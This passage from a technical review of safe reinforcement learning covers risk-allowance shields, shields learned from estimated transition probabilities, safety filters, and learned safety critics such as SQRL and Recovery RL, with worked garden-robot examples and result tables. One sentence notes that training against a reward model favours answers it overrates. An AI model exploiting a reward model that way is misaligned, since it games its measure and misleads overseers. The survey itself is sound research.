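The second condition gives every unsafe state an allowance of 100%. The average allowance starts at the risk limit and can't rise. Every failed run counts as 100% in that average, so the probability of failure can't exceed the limit.

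At the fork, the robot starts with a risk allowance of 50%. It can declare 100% for the left ditch and 0% for the right, which lets it use the left plank, or the reverse, but it can't declare 100% for both. The shield no longer needs any assumption about the path the robot didn't take, because the robot committed to its declaration before the random outcome.

On the route with two planks, the shield can track the robot's remaining allowance instead of its full history. A robot that starts with 20% and takes the first plank has (20% − 10%) / 0.9, or 11.1%, left at the second ditch. The second plank requires 19%, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the first bridge instead, it keeps its 20% and can use the second plank.

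Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under this shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that meets the risk limit, provided the lowest achievable risks are known exactly. *Robust Shielding* extends the method to models with ranges of probabilities and proves that the shield admits exactly the safe policies. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield admits a safe policy only if it comes with a suitable declaration of allowances.

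The 2025 experiments covered six simulated tasks, the largest with about 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly on two tasks where the direct route ran close to lava and the agent had to find a detour. Two standard methods for constrained MDPs learned to stay within the limit but never maximised the reward.

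The agent has to learn how to divide its allowance as well as how to act, which is difficult because the number of possible divisions grows with the number of actions and next states. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The designer splits the risk limit into a separate allowance for each step. The agent may take an action if the risk of taking it and then handing over to a backup policy is below that step's allowance. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. At the fork, this rule blocks both planks however the designer splits the limit, because the agent is certain to fall whichever plank it takes.

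If the backup policy carries no risk, the total risk can't exceed the sum of the allowances. Goodall and Belardinelli state their theorem for any backup policy whose own risk is below the total limit, but that condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the limit is 10%, split into 5% for each of two steps. The first step carries a 9% risk that even the backup policy can't avoid. At the second step, the agent takes an optional action with a 4% risk, which is within the allowance. The total risk is then 12.6%, which exceeds the limit. To prevent this, the designer would first have to subtract the backup policy's 9% from the limit, leaving only 1% to divide between the steps.

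An even split is also very strict. With a limit of 1% and 100 steps, each step gets 0.01%, so the rule would block a plank with a 0.5% risk even if the robot took no other risk. Goodall and Belardinelli say the even split is typically overly conservative. They describe a less strict version that deducts only each step's immediate risk from the limit and carries the rest forward.

They compared their method with the declared allowances on four tasks, giving both methods the exact transition probabilities.

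| Task | Risk limit | Declared allowances: reward | Declared allowances: failures | Allowance per step: reward | Allowance per step: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −26.0 | 1.0% | −21.4 | 4.9% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0.93 | 2.2% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Coloured zones with bombs | 1% | 19.0 | 1.5% | 26.3 | 0.3% |
| Small Pac-Man | 1% | 0.97 | 0.7% | 0.995 | 0.3% |

Each method exceeded the limit on one task, by no more than the reported margin of error. The simpler rule earned more reward on all four tasks, although in theory it excludes some safe policies and the declared allowances permit them all. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the larger set of actions the agent must search when it also chooses allowances. A more permissive shield can therefore lead to a worse policy by making learning harder.

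All these guarantees depend on a correct model of the risks. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drop the model and use a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. The agent again divides a budget among its actions, but the budget limits the expected total cost and not the probability of an accident. The guarantee also has some slack:

expected cost ≤ budget + 2 × (largest error of the network) / (1 − γ)

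With γ at 0.99 and an error of 0.05, the slack is 10, which is as large as the entire cost limit in four of the six robot simulations used as tests. The measured costs were much lower than this bound suggests, and the average cost stayed within the limit except during the first few training steps on two of the tasks. On the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards, the agent earned less reward than some of the methods that broke the limit. The proof that the shield still permits a near-optimal policy covers only environments in which each action has a single possible outcome, so it would not apply to a plank that sometimes holds and sometimes breaks.

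## Shields built while the transition probabilities are being learned

A designer often knows everything that could happen when the garden robot crosses a plank but not how likely each outcome is. Shields computed by model checking from a known model need those probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues (2026) estimate them during training and rebuild the shield as the estimates improve. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. They also assume there is no simulator, so any accidents during training happen in the real world.

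### Acting, counting and rebuilding

The agent starts with an untrained policy and an empty table of transition counts. The program uses this table to compute a first, very uncertain model and a first shield. After every step, the agent adds one to the count of the transition it just saw and updates its policy by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state. After 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities from all the counts and computes a new shield, and the agent continues learning under it.

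Brorholt and colleagues have three aims: a final policy that meets the risk limit, a high reward, and few accidents during training. The third aim conflicts with the other two because an agent that avoids every doubtful action in training may never discover a faster route, or even a safer one.

### How wide the estimates are

Suppose the robot has tried to cross the plank 100 times and fallen 5 times. The simplest estimate of the risk is 5%, but the true figure could easily be 3% or 9%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields that treat such estimates as exact. Agents using these shields often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently failed to meet the required level of safety.

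An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead. One way to calculate the range is Hoeffding's inequality, which puts this margin on either side of the estimate:

margin = √(ln(2/q) / 2N)

N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and q is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. If the model has 100 uncertain transitions and the designer wants all the intervals to contain the true probabilities with probability 90%, q is 0.1% for each transition.

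Brorholt and colleagues mostly use a second method, from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). It starts from a wide interval and treats it as if it were based on a few imaginary observations, between 5 and 10 in these experiments. If the interval starts at almost 0% to 100% and counts as ten observations, its upper end after 100 crossings is the fall rate the robot would have if it had made ten more crossings and fallen every time. The lower end is the rate if it had made ten more without falling.

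| Falls and crossings | Interval from Hoeffding's inequality | Interval from imaginary observations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 0% to 24.5% | 4.5% to 13.6% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 0% to 11.2% | 5.0% to 5.9% |
| 500 in 10,000 | 3.1% to 6.9% | 5.0% to 5.1% |

The second method gives much narrower intervals, but it doesn't guarantee that they contain the truth after any finite number of crossings. When new data contradicts an interval, the method gives less weight to the imaginary observations, and the interval can widen again. Suilen and colleagues point out that this also makes the method suitable for environments whose probabilities change, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes they are fixed.

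Hoeffding's inequality also requires more data than necessary when accidents are rare. Suppose the robot never falls and the designer wants to show, with the same q, that the risk is at most 5%. This takes about 1,520 crossings with Hoeffding's inequality. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact distribution of the counts and requires only 149.

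The confidence level from Hoeffding's inequality also applies to only one set of intervals, and the learning loop computes a new set after every thousand episodes. At 90% confidence, each set has up to a 10% chance of error. Adding these chances over ten sets gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing for the whole of training.

### The worst and best models that fit the data

To give the shield the risk of an eventual accident, the model checker has to combine the probability intervals for single transitions. Suppose a robot's crossing has a 5% to 10% chance of ending in the ditch, a 10% to 40% chance of ending on an icy bank, and a 50% to 85% chance of ending on firm ground. From the icy bank, the robot slides into the ditch half the time.

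The robust reading takes the most dangerous probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 100%. These are 10% for the ditch, 40% for the icy bank and 50% for firm ground, which give a total risk of 30%. The optimistic reading takes the most favourable ones, 5%, 10% and 85%, and arrives at 10%. With a risk limit of 20%, a robust shield blocks the crossing and an optimistic shield allows it. (The optimistic shield that Heck and colleagues define knows the probabilities and is optimistic about the agent instead.)

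### What the shield does when nothing is safe enough

The shield's rule comes from Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and it has two parts:

1. If any action's risk is below the limit, allow every such action and block the rest.
2. Otherwise, allow the action with the lowest risk and any others whose risk is within a small margin of it.

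As in the earlier shields, an action's risk is calculated assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues use a limit of 5%, a margin of one percentage point and a lookahead of 100 steps. If three actions have risks of 12%, 12.8% and 20%, none meets the limit, so the shield allows the first two, which are within one percentage point of the lowest risk.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action the robust shield allows also meets the limit in the true environment. But the theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit under the robust reading, so it doesn't cover the fallback. The fallback can also be very lenient. If the agent has no data and every action's worst-case risk is close to 100%, the risks are all within one percentage point of each other, so the shield allows every action.

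Brorholt and colleagues found that their robust shields relied mainly on the fallback for the first 1,000 episodes. In three of their five tasks, the agent's reward dropped when the first update replaced the initial shield, because the new shield in effect changed the agent's environment. The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

### The shield that stops its own improvement

Suppose the garden has an old bridge with a 4% risk, which the robot has used thousands of times, and a new bridge that has no risk but is untried. Under the robust reading, the new bridge's risk could be nearly 100%, so the shield blocks it. The robot therefore never uses it, the count stays at zero, and the interval never shrinks. More training only adds data about the old bridge. The estimates converge to the true probabilities only if the robot keeps trying every action, which the shield prevents.

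The robust shield doesn't distinguish between an action that data has shown to be dangerous and one about which it has almost no data. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had a similar problem, so they left exploration to a mentor. Brorholt and colleagues have no mentor. Their agent explores by the epsilon-greedy scheme, and it can choose blocked actions on the 5% of steps when it acts at random.

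This means the shield can't guarantee safety during training. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one random action is 99.4%. If the agent walks along a ledge for ten steps and one of its four moves leads over the edge, random exploration alone gives it a 12% chance of falling, however accurate the shield is. The designer accepts some accidents in training to get a better shield and policy later.

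When Brorholt and colleagues also applied the shield to random actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had allowed one route. This hardly mattered in some tasks, because the first route was good enough, but in two others the agent missed more rewarding routes.

Other methods get their data in ways that avoid the trap. Suilen and colleagues explore under the optimistic reading, which draws the agent towards whatever it hasn't tried, and use the robust reading only to compute the final policy. They assume the agent can collect data freely, so accidents during exploration don't count. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues try every action in every state of a simulator before training starts, between 10 and 20,000 times each. With too few samples, the intervals can be so wide that no shield meets the limit. The rewards came close to those of a shield built from the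 true probabilities when there were more samples. But they measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, so a single failure counts as 6.7%, and the measurements can't confirm a much lower risk.

Galesloot and colleagues use a fixed set of records collected by an existing policy. In their largest test, a small Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, they repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The ten worst policies trained with a shield did better on average than the average policy trained without one, whatever the amount of data. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

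An expert can also decide in advance how new data may relax the shield. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the expert writes a safety model that depends on what the agent knows, along with statistically sound rules for updating that knowledge. The shield becomes more permissive as the agent learns, with a probabilistic guarantee for the whole process.

### Reward and safety in five tasks

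Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of their method on five simulated tasks and repeated each run 100 times. They measured the final policy's reward over 1,000 episodes and calculated its risk with a model checker. The table shows the average results for their default configuration, a robust shield with intervals from imaginary observations.

| Task | States | Main danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
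|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Coming too close to a passing plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Slipping into a hole on the way to a goal | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | Slipping on the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Being dragged into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In most tasks, the agent had about as many accidents during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. An unshielded agent was generally less safe, even though it received a penalty for every accident.

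The loss of reward is clearest in the gravity task. The agent collects rewards at a series of checkpoints, each riskier than the last, and can leave early through an exit.

| Agent in the gravity task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust shield, imaginary observations | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Robust shield, Hoeffding's inequality | −2.56 | 0.0% |

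Keeping the risk below 5% lowered the reward by about 10.5 points when the shield used the true probabilities. When the probabilities had to be learned, the reward fell by another 11.6 points and the agent was hardly any safer. With the wider Hoeffding intervals, the total reward was negative, because each step subtracts a small amount. Wider intervals don't always reduce reward, though. In the antlion task, the Hoeffding intervals gave a higher reward (6.33) and a smaller share of unsafe episodes (2.8%) than the narrower ones.

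The best interval between updates also depended on the task. In the gravity task, updating the shield every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 with no unsafe episodes, while updating it every 2,000 gave 12.92 with 8.2% of episodes unsafe. In the antlion task, the frequent updates were worse on both measures, with a reward of −10.74 and 9.7% of episodes unsafe, against 6.06 and 4.0% for the infrequent ones. One possible reason is that an early update fixes the shield around the few routes the agent has tried by then, and those routes may be good or bad.

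### How far ahead the shield looks

At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the more rewarding road. The agent earned 9.57 and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and earned 5.12 without accidents.

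Most of the accidents must happen in the last quarter of the road. If the total risk of 40.1% were spread evenly over the 100 steps, the chance of an accident within the first 75 would be about 32%, far above the 5% limit, and the shorter lookahead would have been enough to block the road. Brorholt and colleagues designed the task to show deferred risk, the same weakness that let the ghosts surround PAC-MAN.

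In the gravity task, the change was gradual:

| Lookahead in steps | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The shield doesn't account for past risk, so small risks add up over the episode when the lookahead is short. But a longer lookahead isn't always more restrictive in practice. In the antlion and sinkholes tasks, lookaheads between 50 and 200 steps gave broadly similar results. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so a lookahead longer than that has no further effect.

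### Why the robust shield was not always safer

In the aircraft task, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The policy trained with the true probabilities was slightly safer, and Brorholt and colleagues found that some less cautious estimates also led to safer policies. The other plane changes altitude at random, so the agent needs a lot of data to learn how it behaves, and until then the shield mostly uses its fallback.

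In the garden example, the fallback can favour the more dangerous option. Suppose the robot has fallen 80 times in 1,000 crossings of the old plank and once in 50 crossings of a new one.

| Plank | Falls and crossings | Optimistic risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 in 1,000 | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| New | 1 in 50 | 1.7% | 18.3% |

Neither plank meets the 5% limit under the robust shield, so the fallback allows the one with the lower worst-case risk, which is the old plank. The optimistic shield blocks the old plank, because even its best-case risk is above 5%, and allows the new one. If the observed frequencies are about right, the robust shield keeps the robot on a plank that is four times as dangerous as the new one. The agent's first route looks safer only because the agent has used it so often.

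The optimistic shield has the opposite weakness, since several accidents may have to happen before there is enough data to rule an action out. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, but haven't tested this.

### When a safety filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield, which it calls a safety filter, need not reduce the reward an agent eventually achieves. The paper compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never has an accident. By this standard, a shielded agent in the gravity task loses nothing by forgoing the reward that the unshielded agent collects before crashing.

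Their perfect filter works like the original zero-risk shield by Alshiekh and colleagues. It replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the safe set, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Alshiekh and colleagues had shown that learning still works under a fixed shield. The new theorem is that the best policy learned with the filter, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy, even if the agent has no information about the filter.

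The adaptive shield and its five tasks don't meet these conditions:

| Condition | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|
| Accidents have probability zero | The limit is 5% |
| Every episode starts where the agent can stay safe forever | True at the crossroads, doubtful where slips or another plane's movements could defeat any policy |
| The filter changes only actions that could lead out of the safe set | The robust shield also blocks actions for lack of data |
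| The filter stays the same | It changes every 1,000 episodes |
| Every action passes through the filter | Random actions bypass it |
| Rewards are bounded and the environment doesn't change | True in all five tasks |

As in the water-tank example, the safe set doesn't depend on how likely the transitions are. A designer who accepts no risk could therefore compute the perfect filter from the map that Brorholt and colleagues take as given, without any learning. At the crossroads, this filter would send the agent down the safe road from the first episode, with the same result as the adaptive shield, 5.12. In the aircraft task, where the agent's plane sometimes fails to follow instructions, there may be no state from which the agent can rule out an accident, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

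Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated robot car in two tasks. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car never hit a wall or a pillar in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered agent. In the task of driving fast around a circle inside walls, it also learned much faster, probably because it spent no time on attempts that ended in a crash. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, reduced accidents but didn't prevent them all.

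Unlike the car, the agents in the five tasks had no simulator to check each action and no stop that was always safe. Better estimates of the probabilities wouldn't be enough to extend the theorem to a 5% limit, because Heck and colleagues proved that for limits above zero, some environments have no shield that is both strongly safe and strongly permissive.

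## Learned safety critics

Shields based on model checking calculate each action's risk from a model of the environment. Such a model is impractical to write for a robot hand with 24 moving joints that turns a cube. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) replaces the model with a safety critic, a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the probability that an action will be followed by a failure. The paper's method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), needs only a signal when a failure happens, such as a fall or a dropped cube.

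### Practising where failures are acceptable

The critic needs examples of failures to learn what leads to them, so SQRL splits training into two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or at low speed with a person nearby. In fine-tuning, it learns the target task while the critic checks its actions.

After each step, the program moves the critic's score Q for the state s and action a towards a target:

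target = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise γ_safe × Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_safe is a discount factor used only for failures. A failure ends the episode, so nothing after it counts.

Suppose the garden robot slides off the plank into the ditch and γ_safe is 0.7. Being in the ditch scores 1, so the target for the move that led there is 0.7, and the target for the move before that becomes 0.49. Over many runs, the risk estimates spread backwards from the ditch to earlier moves. If the final move ends in the ditch only one time in ten and is otherwise harmless, its targets average 0.07.

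Srinivasan and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as success, so the agent encounters many kinds of failure. During pre-training they also favour actions that the critic scores just below the risk limit, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

### Masking the risky actions

At each step, the program samples several actions from the policy and discards those that score above the risk limit. It then picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn more reward in that episode.

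An action's risk depends on what the agent does next. Suppose stepping onto the bank of the ditch is harmless in itself, but a random policy then falls in 40% of the time and a masked policy 2%. With a risk limit of 10%, a critic trained on the random policy's runs would block the step, and one trained on the masked policy's runs would allow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's training data with the masked policy.

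Their program departs from this idea by drawing the next action a′ in the target from the unmasked policy, because early in training the critic rates most actions as dangerous and would reject many safe ones. The resulting score doesn't exactly describe the risk of either the masked or the unmasked policy.

In fine-tuning, the policy learns to maximise the average of

reward + α × (randomness of the policy) + ν × (risk limit − Q(s, a))

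The algorithm adjusts the weights α and ν during training, as other Lagrangian methods do. If the policy's actions score 15% on average and the limit is 10%, the last term is negative, and ν grows until the policy proposes safer actions. Without this term, the policy might come to rely on the mask, as agents can with a shield.

### The theorem and its four assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues state that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below the risk limit, if four assumptions hold:

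1. After pre-training, the critic gives the true discounted probability of failure for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. Any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with a probability above the risk limit.
3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets in fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, at least one action has some chance of leading to another safe state.

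These assumptions apply only to the analysis, not to the experiments. The second excludes ordinary small risks. With a limit of 10%, it rules out a plank that causes a fall on 5% of crossings. The fourth is too weak to support the theorem, because an action with a 99% chance of failure satisfies it. If a robot had only such actions, the mask couldn't keep it within any reasonable limit.

Most of the guarantee depends on the critic being exact, even though it learned on a different task. For example, the critic for a walking robot learned at a target speed of 0.3 metres per second and then evaluated actions at 0.4 metres per second. In another test, the robot's feet had 25% more friction in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

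A critic that is exact for the old policy can still be wrong for the new one, because its scores assume that the agent keeps behaving as before. If the new task rewards speed, small risks can add up. Small risks also add up under a delta-shield, but its risk figures come from a model that people can inspect.

### Failures that the discount hides

Discounting makes the critic's score lower than the probability of failure. For example, at a discount of 0.9, a certain failure 30 steps ahead would score 0.9³⁰, or 0.042, so a 5% limit would not block it. Srinivasan and colleagues used discounts of 0.7 by default and 0.65 for navigation, which lower the scores of distant failures much more.

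| Steps until a certain failure | Score at 0.9 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 27% |
| 7 | 48% | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |

With the default risk limit of 10%, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps passes the check. The program checks again at every step, so the agent can often still turn back when the score rises, unless it is already too late to avoid the failure, as when the ghosts surround PAC-MAN. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures because it limits only the discounted probability of failure, which would be 8.2% for a robot that always fell on its seventh step.

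*EigenSafe* (2025) similarly argues that other learned safety critics often output proxy values that don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe, which makes it hard to trade safety against performance precisely.

A higher discount causes a different problem. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of critic on navigation tasks. As they raised the discount, high scores spread farther from the walls and gave earlier warning. When they raised it too far, the scores spread over so much of the map that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. They settled on discounts between 0.5 and 0.85.

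### Lava, a walking robot and a cube

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a navigation task, an agent whose movements are partly random can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way around. In the second, a four-legged robot has to walk faster than it did in pre-training without falling. In the third, a five-fingered hand that has practised rotating a cube a quarter turn has to rotate it an eighth of a turn farther without dropping it.

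"Learning to be Safe: Deep RL with a Safety Critic" compares SQRL with soft actor-critic without a safety critic and with four earlier approaches to safe learning. One optimises performance when outcomes are bad, another takes a cautious estimate from several critics, a third constrains the expected cost, and the last adds the estimated risk to the objective as a penalty. All the methods were trained in the same two phases.

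In navigation, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling about 1% of the time. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often without the critic. It also learned faster and more steadily with SQRL, because without the critic it kept trying new behaviour that ended in a fall and cut the episode short. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the agent without a critic performed better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to an overly cautious safety policy.

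The risk limit also affected the agent's route. Over several trials, the agent consistently went the long way around the lava with a limit of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a limit of 0.2. A designer can therefore use the limit to make the agent bolder or more careful, but can't read it as the chance of a fall, because later falls are discounted. At a discount of 0.65, a 50% chance of falling four steps later scores only 9%. Srinivasan and colleagues tune the limit and the discount together during pre-training, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

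### Failures before the count begins

SQRL's low failure rates apply to fine-tuning, after the critic has learned from earlier failures. Srinivasan and colleagues plot the failure rates during pre-training but give no totals. Pre-training took 50,000 steps for navigation, 500,000 for walking and a million for the cube. An attempt with the cube lasts at most 100 steps, so the hand made at least 10,000 attempts. If 5% of them had ended in a drop, the hand would have dropped the cube at least 500 times. That many drops are harmless in simulation but might break a physical robot.

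Thananjeyan and colleagues give totals. They pretrained their critics on recorded failures, most of which they produced by deliberately steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first map | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation, second map | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
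| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

The last row involved a real robot with delicate arms. Deliberate collisions under supervision are less dangerous than accidents during free exploration, but people still have to arrange several hundred of them. Fewer may be enough, since 1,000 recorded steps worked well in the first block-lifting task, and at the same rate these would include about 18 failures. Without any pre-training, the method did much worse.

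### Handing over to a recovery policy

SQRL's mask can select only from actions that the task policy proposes. Recovery RL adds a second policy, which takes over whenever the critic scores the proposed action above the risk limit. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy to earn reward and the recovery policy to lower the critic's score.

The handover complicates learning because the task policy proposes one action but observes the result of another. Recovery RL records the result as if the proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

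Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to failures. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, in a comparison that included SQRL. On the surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching nearby obstacles, its ratio was three times that of the next best method.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. In the first block-lifting task, it was in control in at least 95% of failures, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avert it. On the surgical robot, it was never in control when a failure happened, which means the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. They suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. This would help only when the critic detects the danger,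 since the agent would otherwise have no warning to prompt the call.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) hands control to a recovery policy whenever a simulated robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe, without using a critic to trigger the handover. It handles the mixed experience from the two policies differently from Recovery RL, because PPO, its learning algorithm, assumes that the policy being improved chose every action. *SafeExplorer* therefore updates that policy only from the steps on which it was in control, but still counts the reward from the whole run.

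Compared with standard PPO, this reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 for a two-legged runner, 43 for a four-legged one and 21 for a simulated Unitree Go1 robot dog, with final rewards at least as high. On the four-legged runner, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions still ended in a fall. The reduction factors exclude any falls during training of the recovery controller, because a working one is assumed to be already available.

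### Training the critic to overestimate

A safety critic does more harm when it underestimates a risk than when it overestimates one, because an underestimate may lead to an accident, while an overestimate makes the agent miss an opportunity. Training a policy to maximize reward also tends to favor actions whose risks the critic underestimates, much as training a language model against a reward model favors answers that the reward model overrates.

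Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to err on the high side. They add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of the policy's actions)

The weight α here is unrelated to the α in SQRL. The new term raises the scores of actions the current policy would take and lowers the scores of actions in the records. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally common under the policy and in the records, while the estimated risk rises for an action that the policy favours but has rarely tried.

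In five simulated tasks, this method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the risk limit to zero, the agent still failed quite often early in training because the critic was not yet accurate. Failures dropped below the specified limits after about 500 episodes.

They also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. It adds allowances for sampling error and for the change in the policy, and subtracts an amount for the critic's overestimation. The allowance for the policy change is

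√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ at 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the allowance is 14, although no probability can exceed 1. The bound would then be informative only if the critic overestimated the risk by about 0.14 on average.

### Scoring distant failures in full

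Two methods from late 2026 avoid discounting the critic's score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps. If a fall is certain on the last of those steps, a perfect critic would give a 0% chance of staying up, however long the horizon. However, distant failures count for less in training because they are harder to attribute to the present state.

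Ju and colleagues train several such critics and combine their predictions using conditional value at risk, which gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. The method reduced falls when they pushed the robot, disturbed its actions or changed the terrain. With longer horizons, the critics detected more delayed failures but were harder to train and could become too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

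Zheng, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion*, predict a distance instead of a probability. Their critic estimates how close a robot dog will come to an obstacle if a recovery policy takes over:

value of a state = min(present clearance, value of the next state)

A collision 30 steps later lowers the value as much as an immediate one. Overestimates of the clearance are penalised five times as heavily as underestimates.

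The robot plans only ten steps ahead, or 0.2 seconds, and uses the critic to check whether it could still recover at the end of each plan. In 50 simulated trials it never hit the obstacle, and in 98% of them it kept at least two centimetres away. A planner that looked 50 steps ahead without the critic collided in 58% of trials. Zero collisions in 50 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. Unlike SQRL, the method needs a simulator of the robot's movements to test its plans.

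### When the critic has seen nothing similar

A critic trained to be cautious can still confidently give a low risk score to a situation unlike its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how this happens when a filter relies on a learned model of the world. They trained such a model on camera images of a simulated car but left out any runs that entered one of two danger zones. For actions that would take the car into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive into the danger zone.

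One remedy is to treat any prediction that is too uncertain as a failure, with uncertainty measured by the disagreement among several networks. Such disagreement also served as a warning sign for reward models. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
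| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The cautious filter led to a third fewer failures than the simpler one, but more runs ended without a result. Seo and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm playing *Jenga*, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. When they replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had made the tower collapse, fewer towers fell with the cautious filter than with the simpler one. They warn that the model can be wrong even where its uncertainty is low.

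Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, report the strongest recent results on a physical robot. Their critic estimates both the risk of an action and its own uncertainty about that risk, using one network instead of several. A recovery policy takes over if either estimate is too high. They trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. They trained each method in three sessions of three hours.

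| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, ignoring uncertainty | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

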